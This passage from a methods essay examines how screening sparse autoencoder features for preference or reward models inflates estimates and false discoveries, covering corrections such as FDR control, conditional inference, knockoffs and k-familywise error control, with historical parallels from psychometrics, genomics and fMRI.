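2. finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th $p$-value is at most $qk/m$,
3. keeps the first $k$ features.

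With a target of 10%, the procedure sets the cut-off at a correlation of about 0.118 and keeps about 29 real features and 3 null ones. The cut-off adapts to the data. If the 100 real features had correlations of only 0.05, the procedure would usually keep nothing. With 80,000 pairs, it would keep all 100 real features and about 11 null ones, whereas the fixed top 256 contained 156 null features.

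The FDR is an average over repeated datasets, so the share of null features in any one selection can be higher. The procedure also does not correct the estimates. The real features that pass the 0.118 cutoff have an average measured correlation of 0.138, but their true correlation is 0.10.

The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or to have a particular kind of positive dependence. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, argues that this rules out the procedure for SAE features because their test statistics plausibly depend on one another in complicated ways. In practice, the procedure often tolerates moderate dependence. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) is valid under any dependence but divides the target by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is 10.3 here, so a 10% target becomes roughly 1%.

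In this example, splitting the data first has no advantage for finding features, as opposed to measuring them. It reduces the number of features to test to 256, but leaves only 500 pairs for testing them. Even a one-sided Bonferroni test, which uses the sign found in the first half, would require a correlation of about 0.159 in the second half, slightly more than the 0.148 needed without a split.

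### Correcting the estimates

A researcher who has selected features may want a confidence interval for each that accounts for the selection. The procedure of Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005) controls the false coverage rate, the expected share of the reported intervals that miss their true values. If a researcher selects $K$ of $m$ features, the procedure gives each interval an error rate of $0.05K/m$ instead of 0.05. With 256 of 16,384 features selected, each interval extends 0.106 on either side of the estimate instead of 0.062. In a dictionary with no signal, about 13 of the 256 intervals would then miss zero, which matches the 5% target. The theory assumes that the features are independent or have a suitable positive dependence. The intervals are still centred on the inflated estimates.

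Berk and colleagues (2013) construct confidence intervals that stay valid however the researcher chose the regression, even by a hunch, because they simultaneously cover every coefficient in every regression the researcher could have run. To build them, the researcher finds the distribution that the largest test statistic across all these regressions would have by chance, and uses its 95th percentile in place of the usual 1.96. When 16,384 independent features are each correlated with the outcome separately, this multiplier is about 4.7, practically the same as Bonferroni's. Regressions on several features are harder because the number of possible regressions doubles with each added feature, and exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about 20 features.

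Conditional inference uses a narrower description of what the researcher did. Lee and colleagues (2016) and Fithian, Sun and Taylor developed it for selection rules that one can write down exactly. The idea is to compare a selected feature only with what it could have looked like given that it was selected. Write $z$ for the measured correlation divided by its standard error, $\theta$ for the true correlation in the same units, and $t$ for the cut-off. For a feature that passed with a positive sign,

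$$P_\theta(Z \ge z \mid Z > t) = \frac{1-\Phi(z-\theta)}{1-\Phi(t-\theta)}$$

This is the tail of a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with everything below the cut-off removed. The feature measured at 0.094 has $z = 2.97$, and the cut-off is $t = 2.42$. If the feature is null, $\theta = 0$ and the formula gives 0.19. Among null features that pass the screen with a positive sign, about one in five score at least this high. A test that ignored the screen would give a one-sided $p$-value of 0.0015.

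The 95% interval consists of all values of $\theta$ for which this probability lies between 0.025 and 0.975. It runs from −0.12 to 0.15, over twice the length of the ordinary interval. A result just above the cut-off could therefore come from a null feature whose measured correlation was high by chance, or from a moderately strong feature whose measurement was not inflated. The correction changes the interval little for features far above the cut-off. For a measured correlation of 0.15, the interval runs from 0.080 to 0.212, compared with 0.088 to 0.212 without the correction.

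In a real screen, features are selected by rank, so the cut-off depends on the other features. If the features are independent, the researcher can set $t$ to the 256th largest correlation among the others. If they overlap, any change in the labels that moves one correlation also moves others. Lee and colleagues' method handles this by holding fixed the part of the labels unrelated to the feature in question and calculating how far its correlation could fall before it dropped out of the selection. The method assumes normal noise, an approximation that is least reliable for features that rarely fire. It also requires a full account of the selection, so the interval will be wrong if the researcher tried three layers but accounted for only one.

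Fithian, Sun and Taylor also showed how to combine this approach with data splitting. In their method, data carving, the researcher selects on part of the data and then uses the full dataset for inference, conditional on the selection. This uses information in the first part that an ordinary split leaves unused.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) correct estimates for a single winner, such as the best of 36 layers. One version of their estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, given which option won. Another limits the length of the confidence interval, which could otherwise become very long when the runner-up is close. Both need the covariances between the options' estimates, which are easy to obtain for 36 layers tested on the same pairs but much harder for a whole dictionary. Carlson recommends these corrections for picking the best of several machine-written descriptions of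 a feature.

Empirical Bayes methods shrink each estimate by an amount learned from all the others. They treat the true values as draws from a common distribution. If $f(z)$ is the density of the measured values across the dictionary, the expected true value of a feature measured at $z$ is

$$E[\theta \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz}\log f(z)$$

Selection does not bias the formula's estimate, because the estimate is already the average true correlation among all features with the same measured correlation. Suppose 100 of the 16,384 features have a true correlation of 0.05 and the rest have a true correlation of zero. A feature measured at 0.094 then has a 16% chance of being real, and its expected true correlation is 0.008. The formula assumes that the true correlations of all features come from one distribution. Rare and common SAE features may differ in how often they are real, in which case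 a researcher should estimate a separate distribution for each group. Overlap between features makes any such estimate noisier.

The methods give quite different results for the same feature:

| Method | Result for a measured correlation of 0.094 | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.032 to 0.156 | 95% coverage for a feature chosen in advance |
| False coverage rate | −0.012 to 0.200 | At least 95% of the selected features' intervals are right on average |
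| Simultaneous intervals | −0.054 to 0.242 | 95% chance that all 16,384 intervals are right |
| Conditional inference | −0.12 to 0.15 | 95% coverage for a feature that passes the screen |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.008 | Average truth among features measured at 0.094 |

### Knockoffs

The methods so far mostly treat features one at a time. If a dictionary contains ten versions of the same signal, a correlation screen can select all ten. Model-X knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead test whether a feature helps to predict the label once all the other features are known. They do this by generating a synthetic counterpart for each feature, called its knockoff.

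1. The researcher generates a knockoff $\tilde X_j$ for each feature $X_j$ without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. The researcher fits one model to the features and knockoffs together and records the importance of each, $Z_j$ and $\tilde Z_j$.
3. The statistic $W_j = |Z_j| - |\tilde Z_j|$ is positive if the feature beats its knockoff.
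4. For any cut-off $t$, let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features whose statistic is $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number whose statistic is $-t$ or lower. The researcher keeps every feature at or above the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\,N_+(t)$$

The threshold works because a null feature is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates the number of null features above $t$. Adding 1 to this count guarantees that the FDR is at most $q$ in finite samples, regardless of how the features depend on one another or how the label depends on them. The guarantee requires the researcher to know the joint distribution of the features. The method looks promising for SAEs because researchers can estimate this distribution by running the language model on unlimited unlabelled text.

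Enkhbayar applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative. He tested the 512 most active of the dictionary's 32,768 features. He estimated their covariance matrix from the same sentences, drew knockoffs from a normal distribution with that covariance, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. With a target FDR of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. He concludes that about 25% of highly active features encode sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

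The first difficulty is that the knockoffs are normally distributed. One of the highest-ranked features fires on only 5.2% of the sentences and is exactly zero on the rest. A normally distributed knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so the two are not interchangeable and the exact guarantee no longer holds. The damage may be modest, because logistic regression responds largely to means and covariances, which the knockoffs match. A quick check would be to shuffle the labels many times and count how often the procedure selects any features. If the method works as claimed, that should happen in at most 10% of the shuffles. Enkhbayar reports no such check.

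The conclusion about the other 383 features is also too strong. Of these, 203 had a positive statistic and 180 a zero or negative one, close to the even split expected if they added nothing to the other features. But a feature can add nothing and still track sentiment. If two features are near-copies, neither helps once the other is known, and the test may select neither. Overlap also weakens the test, because the more the features overlap, the more closely the normal knockoffs must resemble the originals, and a real feature cannot easily score higher than a near-copy of itself. The 25% is best read as the share of the 512 features that detectably add information the others don't provide.

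The strongly negative statistics, which reached −0.445, may be chance results from null features. Enkhbayar reads them as signs of misleading features that a correlation screen would have selected, but null features should produce negative statistics half the time, and the knockoff procedure uses these cases to estimate its false positives. With 129 features selected, the threshold formula implies that at most 11 features had a statistic of −0.158 or lower. A new draw of knockoffs might well give a different set of negative features.

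Enkhbayar reports that the selected features' statistics are on average 5.4 times the size of the rejected ones'. This figure makes the results look stronger than they are, because any threshold creates such a gap. Selecting the top quarter of pure normal noise would give a ratio of about 2.

The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences used for training. The paper attributes it in one place to a classifier using only the 129 selected features, and in another to the one fitted on all 512 features and their knockoffs. The accuracy expected from noise alone depends on which description is correct. An equal-weight score of the best 129 out of 512 null features would reach about 61% on 4,096 training sentences, so 77.4% would be clear evidence of signal. An unpenalised linear fit to 1,024 columns of noise would reach about 72%, though the penalty would lower that. Measuring accuracy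 on held-out reviews would have avoided the problem.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". An FDR guarantee does not support this, because it limits only the average proportion of false discoveries over many datasets. Carlson offers a guarantee closer to what such a researcher wants, which limits the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries (the $k$-familywise error rate). With $k = 1$, this is the same goal as Bonferroni's. With $k = 5$ and a 5% level, the researcher has a 95% chance of making at most four false discoveries.

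Carlson is an economist, and his framework is meant for finding unexpected patterns in texts such as survey answers. An SAE turns each text into a list of zeros and ones that records which features fired anywhere in it. The researcher drops the features that never fire and computes a test statistic for each of the rest, for example the standardised difference in firing rate between two groups. The cut-off comes from a simulation:

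1. Subtract each feature's average, then multiply each text's whole row of values by one random draw from a standard normal distribution.
2. Recompute all the test statistics and record the $k$-th largest.
3. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off.
4. Reject every null hypothesis whose real statistic exceeds it. If there are at least $k$ rejections, recompute the cut-off for the remaining features together with $k-1$ of the rejected ones, using the least favourable choice of these, and continue until nothing new passes.

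The multiplier bootstrap gives all the features in a text the same random multiplier, so the simulated statistics keep the dependence between features in the real data. The researcher therefore doesn't need to assume that features are independent or guard against the worst possible dependence. This makes the method a better match for SAE features than most alternatives, but it requires the texts to be independent. For preference data with several labels per pair, the natural adjustment would be to use one multiplier per pair or per annotator.

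Carlson proves that the guarantee holds in large samples even when there are far more features than texts, as long as $k$ stays small. The proof requires $k^8\log^5(pn)/n$ to approach zero, where $p$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of texts. With 16,384 features and 1,000 texts, this quantity is above 1,000 even for $k = 1$. The theorem therefore provides little direct evidence that the guarantee holds at realistic sizes, so the simulations matter more.

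Carlson took SAE data from a real survey experiment, assigned people to made-up treatment groups so that every discovery would be false, and drew 2,000 datasets for each setting. The error rate exceeded its limit only for $k = 1$ with 150 texts, the smallest sample tried. In all other settings the method was conservative, making fewer errors than allowed, probably because very rare features produce fewer extreme statistics than the normal multipliers imply. When he restricted the test to features that fired in 1% to 99% of answers, the method became noticeably less conservative in larger samples.

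He then reanalysed several published experiments. In one, people read an expert's explanation that pent-up demand had caused inflation and later wrote their own explanations.

| Experiment | Texts | Features | Discoveries, $k=1$ | Discoveries, $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| News articles about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Reasons for opposing police defunding | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |

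A Bonferroni correction gave 97 discoveries in the first experiment and the same 3 in the second, so most of the gain comes from allowing four false discoveries and only a little from modelling the dependence. Some of the extra discoveries are meaningful. In the second experiment, the three features that passed at $k=1$ were of no interest (one fired on "a" or "an" before "result"), but those that passed at $k=5$ included supply, demand and labour shortages. Carlson also reported 128 discoveries in a study of writing with ChatGPT, but this result deserves more caution because the study had only 138 texts, fewer than any of his simulations.

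This guarantee also bounds the share of false discoveries. If at most four of 162 are false, the share is at most 2.5%. Even if the researcher added the next 13 features on the list and all 13 were null, the share would stay below 10%. Carlson calls this control of the false discovery exceedance. FDR control is often mistaken for this kind of guarantee.

### When everything is significant

More data makes all of these tests better at detecting real relations, including ones too small to matter. With about 220,000 pairs, a feature with a true correlation of 0.01 has a 50% chance of passing Bonferroni. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, show that this is a particular problem for SAEs, because many features respond slightly to concepts other than their main one. They prove that as the sample grows, the probability of selecting every feature that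 responds to an affected concept approaches 1, with or without Bonferroni. For example, if a treatment makes people in photographs more likely to wear glasses, even features that respond only slightly to glasses will eventually pass the test.

Their remedy, Neural Effect Search, finds one feature at a time. It first tests all features with a Bonferroni correction and keeps only the significant feature with the largest effect. It then groups the sample by that feature's activation, for instance above and below the median, and tests the remaining features within those groups. It also removes from the remaining features whatever the kept feature can predict, separately for treated and untreated cases. A feature that only tracked the first one should then show no difference between treated and untreated cases. The search repeats until no remaining feature is significant.

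Mencattini and colleagues tested this on simulated trials built from celebrity photographs. The treatment changed how often people wore glasses and hats, the dictionary had 9,216 features, and the sample sizes ran from 30 to 1,000. With larger samples or effects, every method found the two features that best matched glasses and hats. But the ordinary $t$-test, FDR control and Bonferroni also returned a growing number of other features, while Neural Effect Search mostly returned only the right two. When each method had to return exactly two features, the standard methods tended to pick two related to glasses or two related to hats, and miss the other effect.

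In trials with no effect, Neural Effect Search returned no features, and Bonferroni and FDR control returned almost none. A rule that keeps the top $k$ features always returns $k$ features, even when there is no effect. Most screens for reward models use this kind of rule, so they cannot show that a dictionary contains nothing useful.

These results depend on how one counts errors. Mencattini and colleagues accept one correct feature per concept, so a second feature that truly responds to glasses counts as a mistake. Under FDR control it is a correct discovery, because it really is related to the treatment. The right standard depends on whether the researcher wants a short list of distinct causes or everything related to the label. The proof that the search finds the right features assumes that each affected concept has one feature that represents it more strongly than it represents anything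 else. Mencattini and colleagues describe a similar assumption as their strongest. The proof also assumes a randomised treatment. Preference labels are not randomised, so someone building a reward model who used the search on them would get a less redundant list but no evidence of causation.

The one real trial used 44 videos of ants, some of which had received a substance that affects grooming. The search returned two of 4,608 features. One was the best predictor of grooming in the dictionary, although it matched human annotations only loosely (an F1 score of 0.398, where 1 is perfect). The other responded to a coloured mark in the background that happened to coincide with the treatment. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove this kind of confound. Mencattini and colleagues ran this search without the Bonferroni correction because the sample was so small. The trial therefore shows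 that the method can recover a known effect, but gives little evidence of how well it avoids false ones.

### Whether held-out accuracy is enough

A builder of a reward model might reasonably ask why any of this is necessary. If the finished tool predicts preferences well on held-out data, that accuracy is a fair estimate whether or not some of its features are null. Strict correction can even make the tool worse. Take the earlier case of 100 features with a true correlation of 0.10 among 16,384, and suppose the builder adds up the kept features with equal weights:

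| Rule for keeping features | Real features kept | Null features kept | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni at 5% | 7 | 0 | 60% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 29 | 3 | 69% |
| Best cut-off for prediction | 48 | 22 | 72% |
| Top 256 | 73 | 183 | 68% |

The most accurate tool contains 22 null features, almost a third of its total. Loosening the cut-off adds both real and null features, and up to a point the real ones improve accuracy more than the null ones reduce it. A builder who cares only about accuracy should choose the cut-off on validation data and ignore significance.

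The argument fails when people use the features individually. Builders choose this kind of reward model partly because a reader can trace a score back to named features. In the most accurate tool, 22 of the 70 feature names describe nothing that the judges care about, and the tool's 72% accuracy doesn't show which ones. An auditor who reads the list might report that judges reward a property they are indifferent to, or delete a feature that seems objectionable and wrongly believe that this removed a bias. Researchers who publish findings about individual features tend to acknowledge this problem. Movva and colleagues, for instance, apply a Bonferroni correction when they report which features predict preference.

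People who edit a model through its features need more than a corrected test. They may suppress a feature by setting it to zero, or steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied whether editing features selected by association has the expected effects. Their selection method included a Benjamini–Hochberg step, and they measured the effects on separate prompts.

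One example used the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and 39 features selected for that type of task. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. This example was chosen afterwards to illustrate the point, but the broader results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions based on linear probes got the direction of the change right in only 17–35% of the cases where zeroing a feature had any effect. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in activation, were right in 91–97%. The probes may have scored below 50% partly because they read only the final token, and so predicted no change for features that fired elsewhere.

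Guo and colleagues also explain why a larger sample would not necessarily help. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies across the activations they produce. But an edit can push the activations in a direction that no prompt in the data does, and the observed correlations are then compatible with any effect of the edit.

A builder can use all 70 features in the tool, which preserves its accuracy, and name only the 32 that pass at a 10% FDR in the documentation. The builder can also re-measure each feature's correlation on the 2,000 held-out pairs, with a standard error of about 0.022, no selection bias and no extra labelling. The accuracy measured on those pairs remains valid as long as the builder doesn't then use the new correlations to drop features from the tool.

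## Historical record: the same error in psychology, genetics and brain imaging

Measuring selected features again on new data is an old remedy for selection bias. Psychologists who built tests in the 1940s tried many questions on a group of people, kept the ones whose answers best predicted an outcome such as grades, and added up the answers. Screening features and summing them with equal weights is the same procedure. Geneticists and neuroscientists later used it on genes and small regions of the brain, and in several cases someone checked the results on new data.

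### Test items chosen by chance

In 1950, the psychologist Edward Cureton built a test that could not measure anything. He took 85 tags, each numbered on one side. For each of 29 students, he shook the tags, threw them on a table and noted which ones landed number up. He compared the throws with the students' course grades, kept the 24 tags that best separated good grades from poor ones, and scored every student on those. The scores correlated at 0.82 with the grades.

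The earlier formula for an equal-weight score of null features also gives 0.82 for 24 items chosen from 85 with 29 people. Vul and Pashler (2012) recall in *Voodoo and circularity errors* that Cureton used the word "baloney" for the predictive power of such a test.

Albert Kurtz had reported the same failure with a real test two years earlier. He wanted a scoring key for the Rorschach inkblot test that would identify good sales managers in life insurance. He had the records of 80 managers, 42 rated satisfactory and 38 unsatisfactory. In their answers he found 32 signs that were more common in one group than the other. A key based on these signs classified 79 of the 80 managers correctly, but when it was applied to 41 new managers, its correlation with success was 0.02.

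Psychologists concluded from such cases that they should choose and key the items on one group of people and calculate the validity of the finished test on another. In 1951 Charles Mosier described double cross-validation, in which the researcher splits the sample in two, builds a separate key on each half and tests each key on the other half. This uses everyone's answers for both building and testing, and it gives two estimates of validity, each from people who were not used to build the key being tested. Repeating a feature screen inside each fold of a cross-validation extends this to more than two parts. The rule never became routine, though. Cascio and Aguinis (2005), in *Test Development and Use*, still chose cross-validation as one of five areas in which test developers needed guidance.

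### Genes selected outside cross-validation

By the late 1990s, microarrays could measure the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample. Several groups reported that a few genes could separate tumours from healthy tissue, or one type of leukaemia from another, with almost no errors. They had often used cross-validation, but only after using all of the samples to choose the genes.

Christophe Ambroise and Geoffrey McLachlan reanalysed two of these datasets in 2002. One had 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes, the other 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. When they selected genes first and cross-validated afterwards, a small set of genes gave an error rate at or near zero. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the error rate was about 15% for the colon samples and 5% for leukaemia. They also shuffled the colon diagnoses at random, which makes the true error rate 50%, and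 selecting genes first still gave a far lower estimate.

This is the same mistake as ranking SAE features on all the preference pairs and cross-validating only the scoring head. The two datasets also show that the mistake is little evidence for or against a real signal. Gene activity does distinguish the two leukaemias very well, and the faulty procedure exaggerated that result only slightly.

In 2005, Stefan Michiels and colleagues reanalyzed seven of the largest studies that had used microarrays to predict cancer patients' outcomes, repeating the gene selection on many random subsets of each study's patients. The selected genes changed greatly from one subset to the next, and in five of the seven studies the resulting classifiers did no better than chance on the remaining patients.

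Reward model builders should expect similar instability. In the earlier example, 100 of 16,384 features have a true correlation of 0.05 with preference. If two researchers each screened that dictionary on their own 1,000 pairs and kept 256 features, their lists would share only about seven features, and about half of those would be null. Ranking the features again on different subsets of the data is therefore an easy way to check a published list, and it needs no new labels.

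### Brain regions chosen for their correlations

In 2009 the psychologist Hal Pashler sent Cureton's paper to the statistician Andrew Gelman, who posted Pashler's letter on his blog (Gelman, 2009, *A longstanding principle in statistics*). "Just swap voxels for items, and it's the same problem", Pashler wrote. Voxels are the small cubes into which a brain scanner divides its image. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in 40,000 to 500,000 of them, as a rough sign of brain activity.

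Pashler had just helped to write a critique of studies that correlated such activity with personality or emotion. Some of the published correlations were extraordinary. One group had reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and activity in one small region. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that correlations this high should almost never occur, because neither quantity can be measured well enough. If a measure's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself, then

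$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A\times\text{reliability}_B}$$

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" (Vul et al., 2009) estimates the reliability of personality scales at no more than about 0.8 and that of voxel measurements at about 0.7. Even if a personality trait and brain activity were perfectly related, the expected correlation between their measurements would then be only 0.74. The same check works for preference data. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, no feature can have a true correlation above 0.5 with them.

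To find out where the high correlations came from, Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Of the 53 groups that answered, 28 had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74 in a slightly larger set, 66 came from this procedure.

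Vul and colleagues tested the procedure on pure noise by simulating 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels. With so few people, a voxel needed a correlation of at least 0.7 to pass their threshold. Averaging the selected voxels then raised the correlation further, as adding up screened features does. The resulting scatterplots looked convincing and had no suspicious outliers.

Selection can also make two groups appear to differ. In one of the surveyed studies, activity in the insula had a correlation of 0.88 with jealousy in men and −0.03 in women, and another brain region showed the reverse pattern. But the researchers had picked the insula voxel for its high correlation in men and the other voxel for its high correlation in women, so noise alone could have produced both results. The same problem arises when someone screens features on one group of annotators and then finds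 that the selected features predict that group's preferences better than another group's.

### Noise that could be decoded

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called using the same data for selection and estimation "double dipping". They demonstrated it with a real experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They asked whether activity in one brain region revealed the type of object and the type of judgement.

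The researchers first used all the scans to select voxels that differed between any two conditions. They then split the scans, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the object type and the judgement with over 90% accuracy. When they replaced the brain data with random numbers, the classifier did equally well.

They then repeated the analysis without using the test scans to select voxels. Accuracy on random numbers fell to chance, as did accuracy for the judgement on the real data. Accuracy for the object type on the real data fell to about 75% but remained significant. Before the correction, the accuracies had not distinguished the real effect from the spurious one.

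A second, less familiar demonstration shows that selection can bias results even when the selected features have passed a strict test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels in which a block of 100 was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They searched for the block by comparing A with D, properly corrected for multiple tests, and found the right place. But voxels at the block's edge were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their activity in condition A. When they compared A with B in the selected voxels, they found a significant difference at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, even though none existed.

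Suppose a researcher selects features that fire more on helpful answers than on rude ones, then tests whether those features fire more on helpful answers than on harmless ones. The second comparison is biased even if the first is sound, because both use the same helpful answers.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues looked for double dipping in all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found it in 57 (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that these papers' main claims were wrong, since many of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

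### What a corrected test protects

Some of the criticized researchers replied that they had been misread. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued that searching the whole brain for regions with a real correlation is a single valid test, provided it corrects for the number of voxels. They said the correlations reported afterwards only describe what the test found. They accepted that these correlations are biased upwards, but estimated the bias at about 0.12 and called it modest. They also noted that noise alone would rarely produce very large correlations in studies of typical size.

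Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”*, agreed that a properly corrected search can show where a correlation exists, but disputed most of the other points in the comments. The average study in their sample had 18 participants, but those with correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 and had at most 16. The estimate of 0.12 came from comparing selected correlations with unselected ones, which were probably also too high because journals favour significant results.

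Researchers also drew conclusions from these numbers. One group wrote that activity in a brain region explained 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, while a personality questionnaire explained 16%, and suggested that brain measures might explain much more of human behaviour than questionnaires do. The comparison was unfair because the group had selected the brain region for its correlation with that accuracy but had not selected the questionnaire that way. Comparing the best of 16,384 features with a single baseline such as length would be unfair for the same reason.

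Only one group had reanalysed its data by the time of the reply. Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford found that a correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56 with cross-validation, which cut the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%.

Whether a valid test is enough also depends on what researchers want to know. In another post on the dispute, Gelman (2009) pointed out that corrections for multiple tests guard against false alarms when the true effect is zero, but hardly any difference in the brain is exactly zero. As with SAE features, a large enough study would then find significant voxels nearly everywhere, and only their effect sizes would be informative.

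*Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) later presented answers from five critics and defenders of the field's methods. All five agreed that an effect size estimated from the data used for selection is not a useful measure, that a corrected search is a valid way to find effects, and that researchers should keep exploring their data. They disagreed about whether a paper should ever print the inflated figures, even with a warning.

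They also disagreed about the cost of the remedy. Thomas Nichols thought that research budgets were too small to demand one set of participants to find an effect and another to measure it. He also said that splitting each person's scans into two halves does not produce two independent datasets, because the same people appear in both. The group agreed on a rule that claims about a population require independent people, while claims about the people scanned require only independent scans of them. For preference data, the equivalent is to hold out every label from some annotators when the claim is about what people in general prefer. Nichols's objection about budgets is weaker there, because new preference labels usually cost far less than brain scans.

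Three years after the dispute began, Vul and Pashler had the impression that biased correlations had become rare in new papers. They still knew of only one reanalysis of old data.

Scott Marek and colleagues (2022) later measured how large these correlations are, using three datasets with scans of nearly 50,000 people. They correlated measures of brain structure and connectivity with cognitive ability and mental health. The median correlation was 0.01 in absolute size, the top 1% were above 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. A typical study in the field had about 25 participants, which gives a 99% confidence interval of about 0.52 on either side of the estimate. Marek and colleagues concluded that such research needs thousands of people.

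Tamás Spisák, Ulrike Bingel and Tor Wager replied in 2023 that models combining many brain measurements can replicate with a few hundred people or fewer for some traits, if researchers estimate the models' accuracy by cross-validation. Both findings can be right, because a combined score can predict well even when its individual parts are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting one feature with a correlation of 0.06, a researcher needs about 2,200 preference pairs if they choose the feature in advance, and about 8,500 if it must pass a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 features.

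A different kind of circularity can occur even when the statistics are perfect. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than 3,000 studies of brain networks presented known facts as new because they did not test their discoveries against existing knowledge. A researcher who reports that a feature predicts preference, without checking whether response length predicts it equally well, may be making the same mistake.

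### Candidate genes and genome-wide studies

In genetics, testing fewer candidates has not always been safer. In the 1990s and 2000s, most researchers looking for the genetic causes of common diseases chose a gene for biological reasons and tested whether some variant of it was more common in patients. They usually had a few hundred participants and used a threshold of $p<0.05$.

Few of the reported genetic associations replicated. In 2002, Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed more than 600 of them. Other groups had studied 166 of these often enough to judge, and only six had replicated consistently. Richard Border and colleagues (2019) tested 18 of the most studied genes for depression in samples of between 62,000 and 443,000 people. As a group, these genes were no more strongly related to depression than genes chosen at random.

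Each of the original studies had tested only a few variants, but many laboratories were running such studies, each could try several variants and subgroups, and journals were more likely to publish positive results. The literature as a whole therefore worked like a screen with a lenient cut-off. A plausible explanation of a gene's function did not compensate for this. Similarly, restricting a search to features with plausible names probably would not justify accepting any that reach $p<0.05$.

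Genome-wide association studies test millions of variants without a prior hypothesis about any of them, and have a far better record. Their usual threshold is $p<5\times10^{-8}$, a Bonferroni correction for a million independent tests. (For the 2.3 million features of Qwen3-8B, the same correction would give $2.2\times10^{-8}$.) The field also came to expect a second, independent sample for any new finding. In depression, David Howard and colleagues (2019) found 102 associated variants among about 807,000 people. They retested these variants in another 1.3 million people, and 87 passed a correction for multiple tests.

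The strict threshold prevents most false discoveries but still leaves the estimates for weaker variants too high, which is one reason for the second sample. Neither the threshold nor the second sample removes confounds. Several groups had concluded from genome-wide studies of height that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern ones. In 2019, two teams repeated the analysis with data from the UK Biobank, whose participants have more uniform ancestry, and most of the evidence disappeared. The earlier studies had partly confused the effects of genes with other differences between populations. Response length can similarly confound a preference dataset of any size.

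### Flexible analysis and preregistration

In the 2010s psychologists discovered that they could produce false findings without screening thousands of variables. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect and a researcher who made four ordinary choices after seeing the data: which of two outcomes to report, whether to add more participants, whether to adjust for gender, and which of three conditions to compare. With all four choices open, 61% of the experiments produced a result significant at the 5% level. Each choice alone raised the rate to between 8% and 13%. Researchers screening features make similar choices about the layer, the firing threshold, the number of features and the rule for combining tokens.

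Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in 2013 that this can happen even when the researcher tries only one analysis, if different data would have led to a different choice. Bob in the earlier example, for instance, looked at a plot before deciding which change in weight to study. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, so they divide the neurons by how active they were before the treatment. The quiet neurons now appear to have become more active and the active ones less so. Noise would also produce this pattern, because neurons that were unusually quiet by chance in the first measurement tend to be closer to average in the second.

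One response was to repeat published studies. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies, and Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. In both projects, the effects in the repeats averaged about half the size of the original effects.

Another response was preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Some journals go further and accept a paper based on its plan, a format called a registered report. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared registered reports with ordinary psychology papers. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large, publicly funded US heart disease trials from before and after 2000, when registration became a requirement.

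| Comparison | Original or unregistered | Repeated or registered |
|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration: significant results | 97% | 36% |
| Camerer and colleagues: significant results in the original direction | 100% | 62% |
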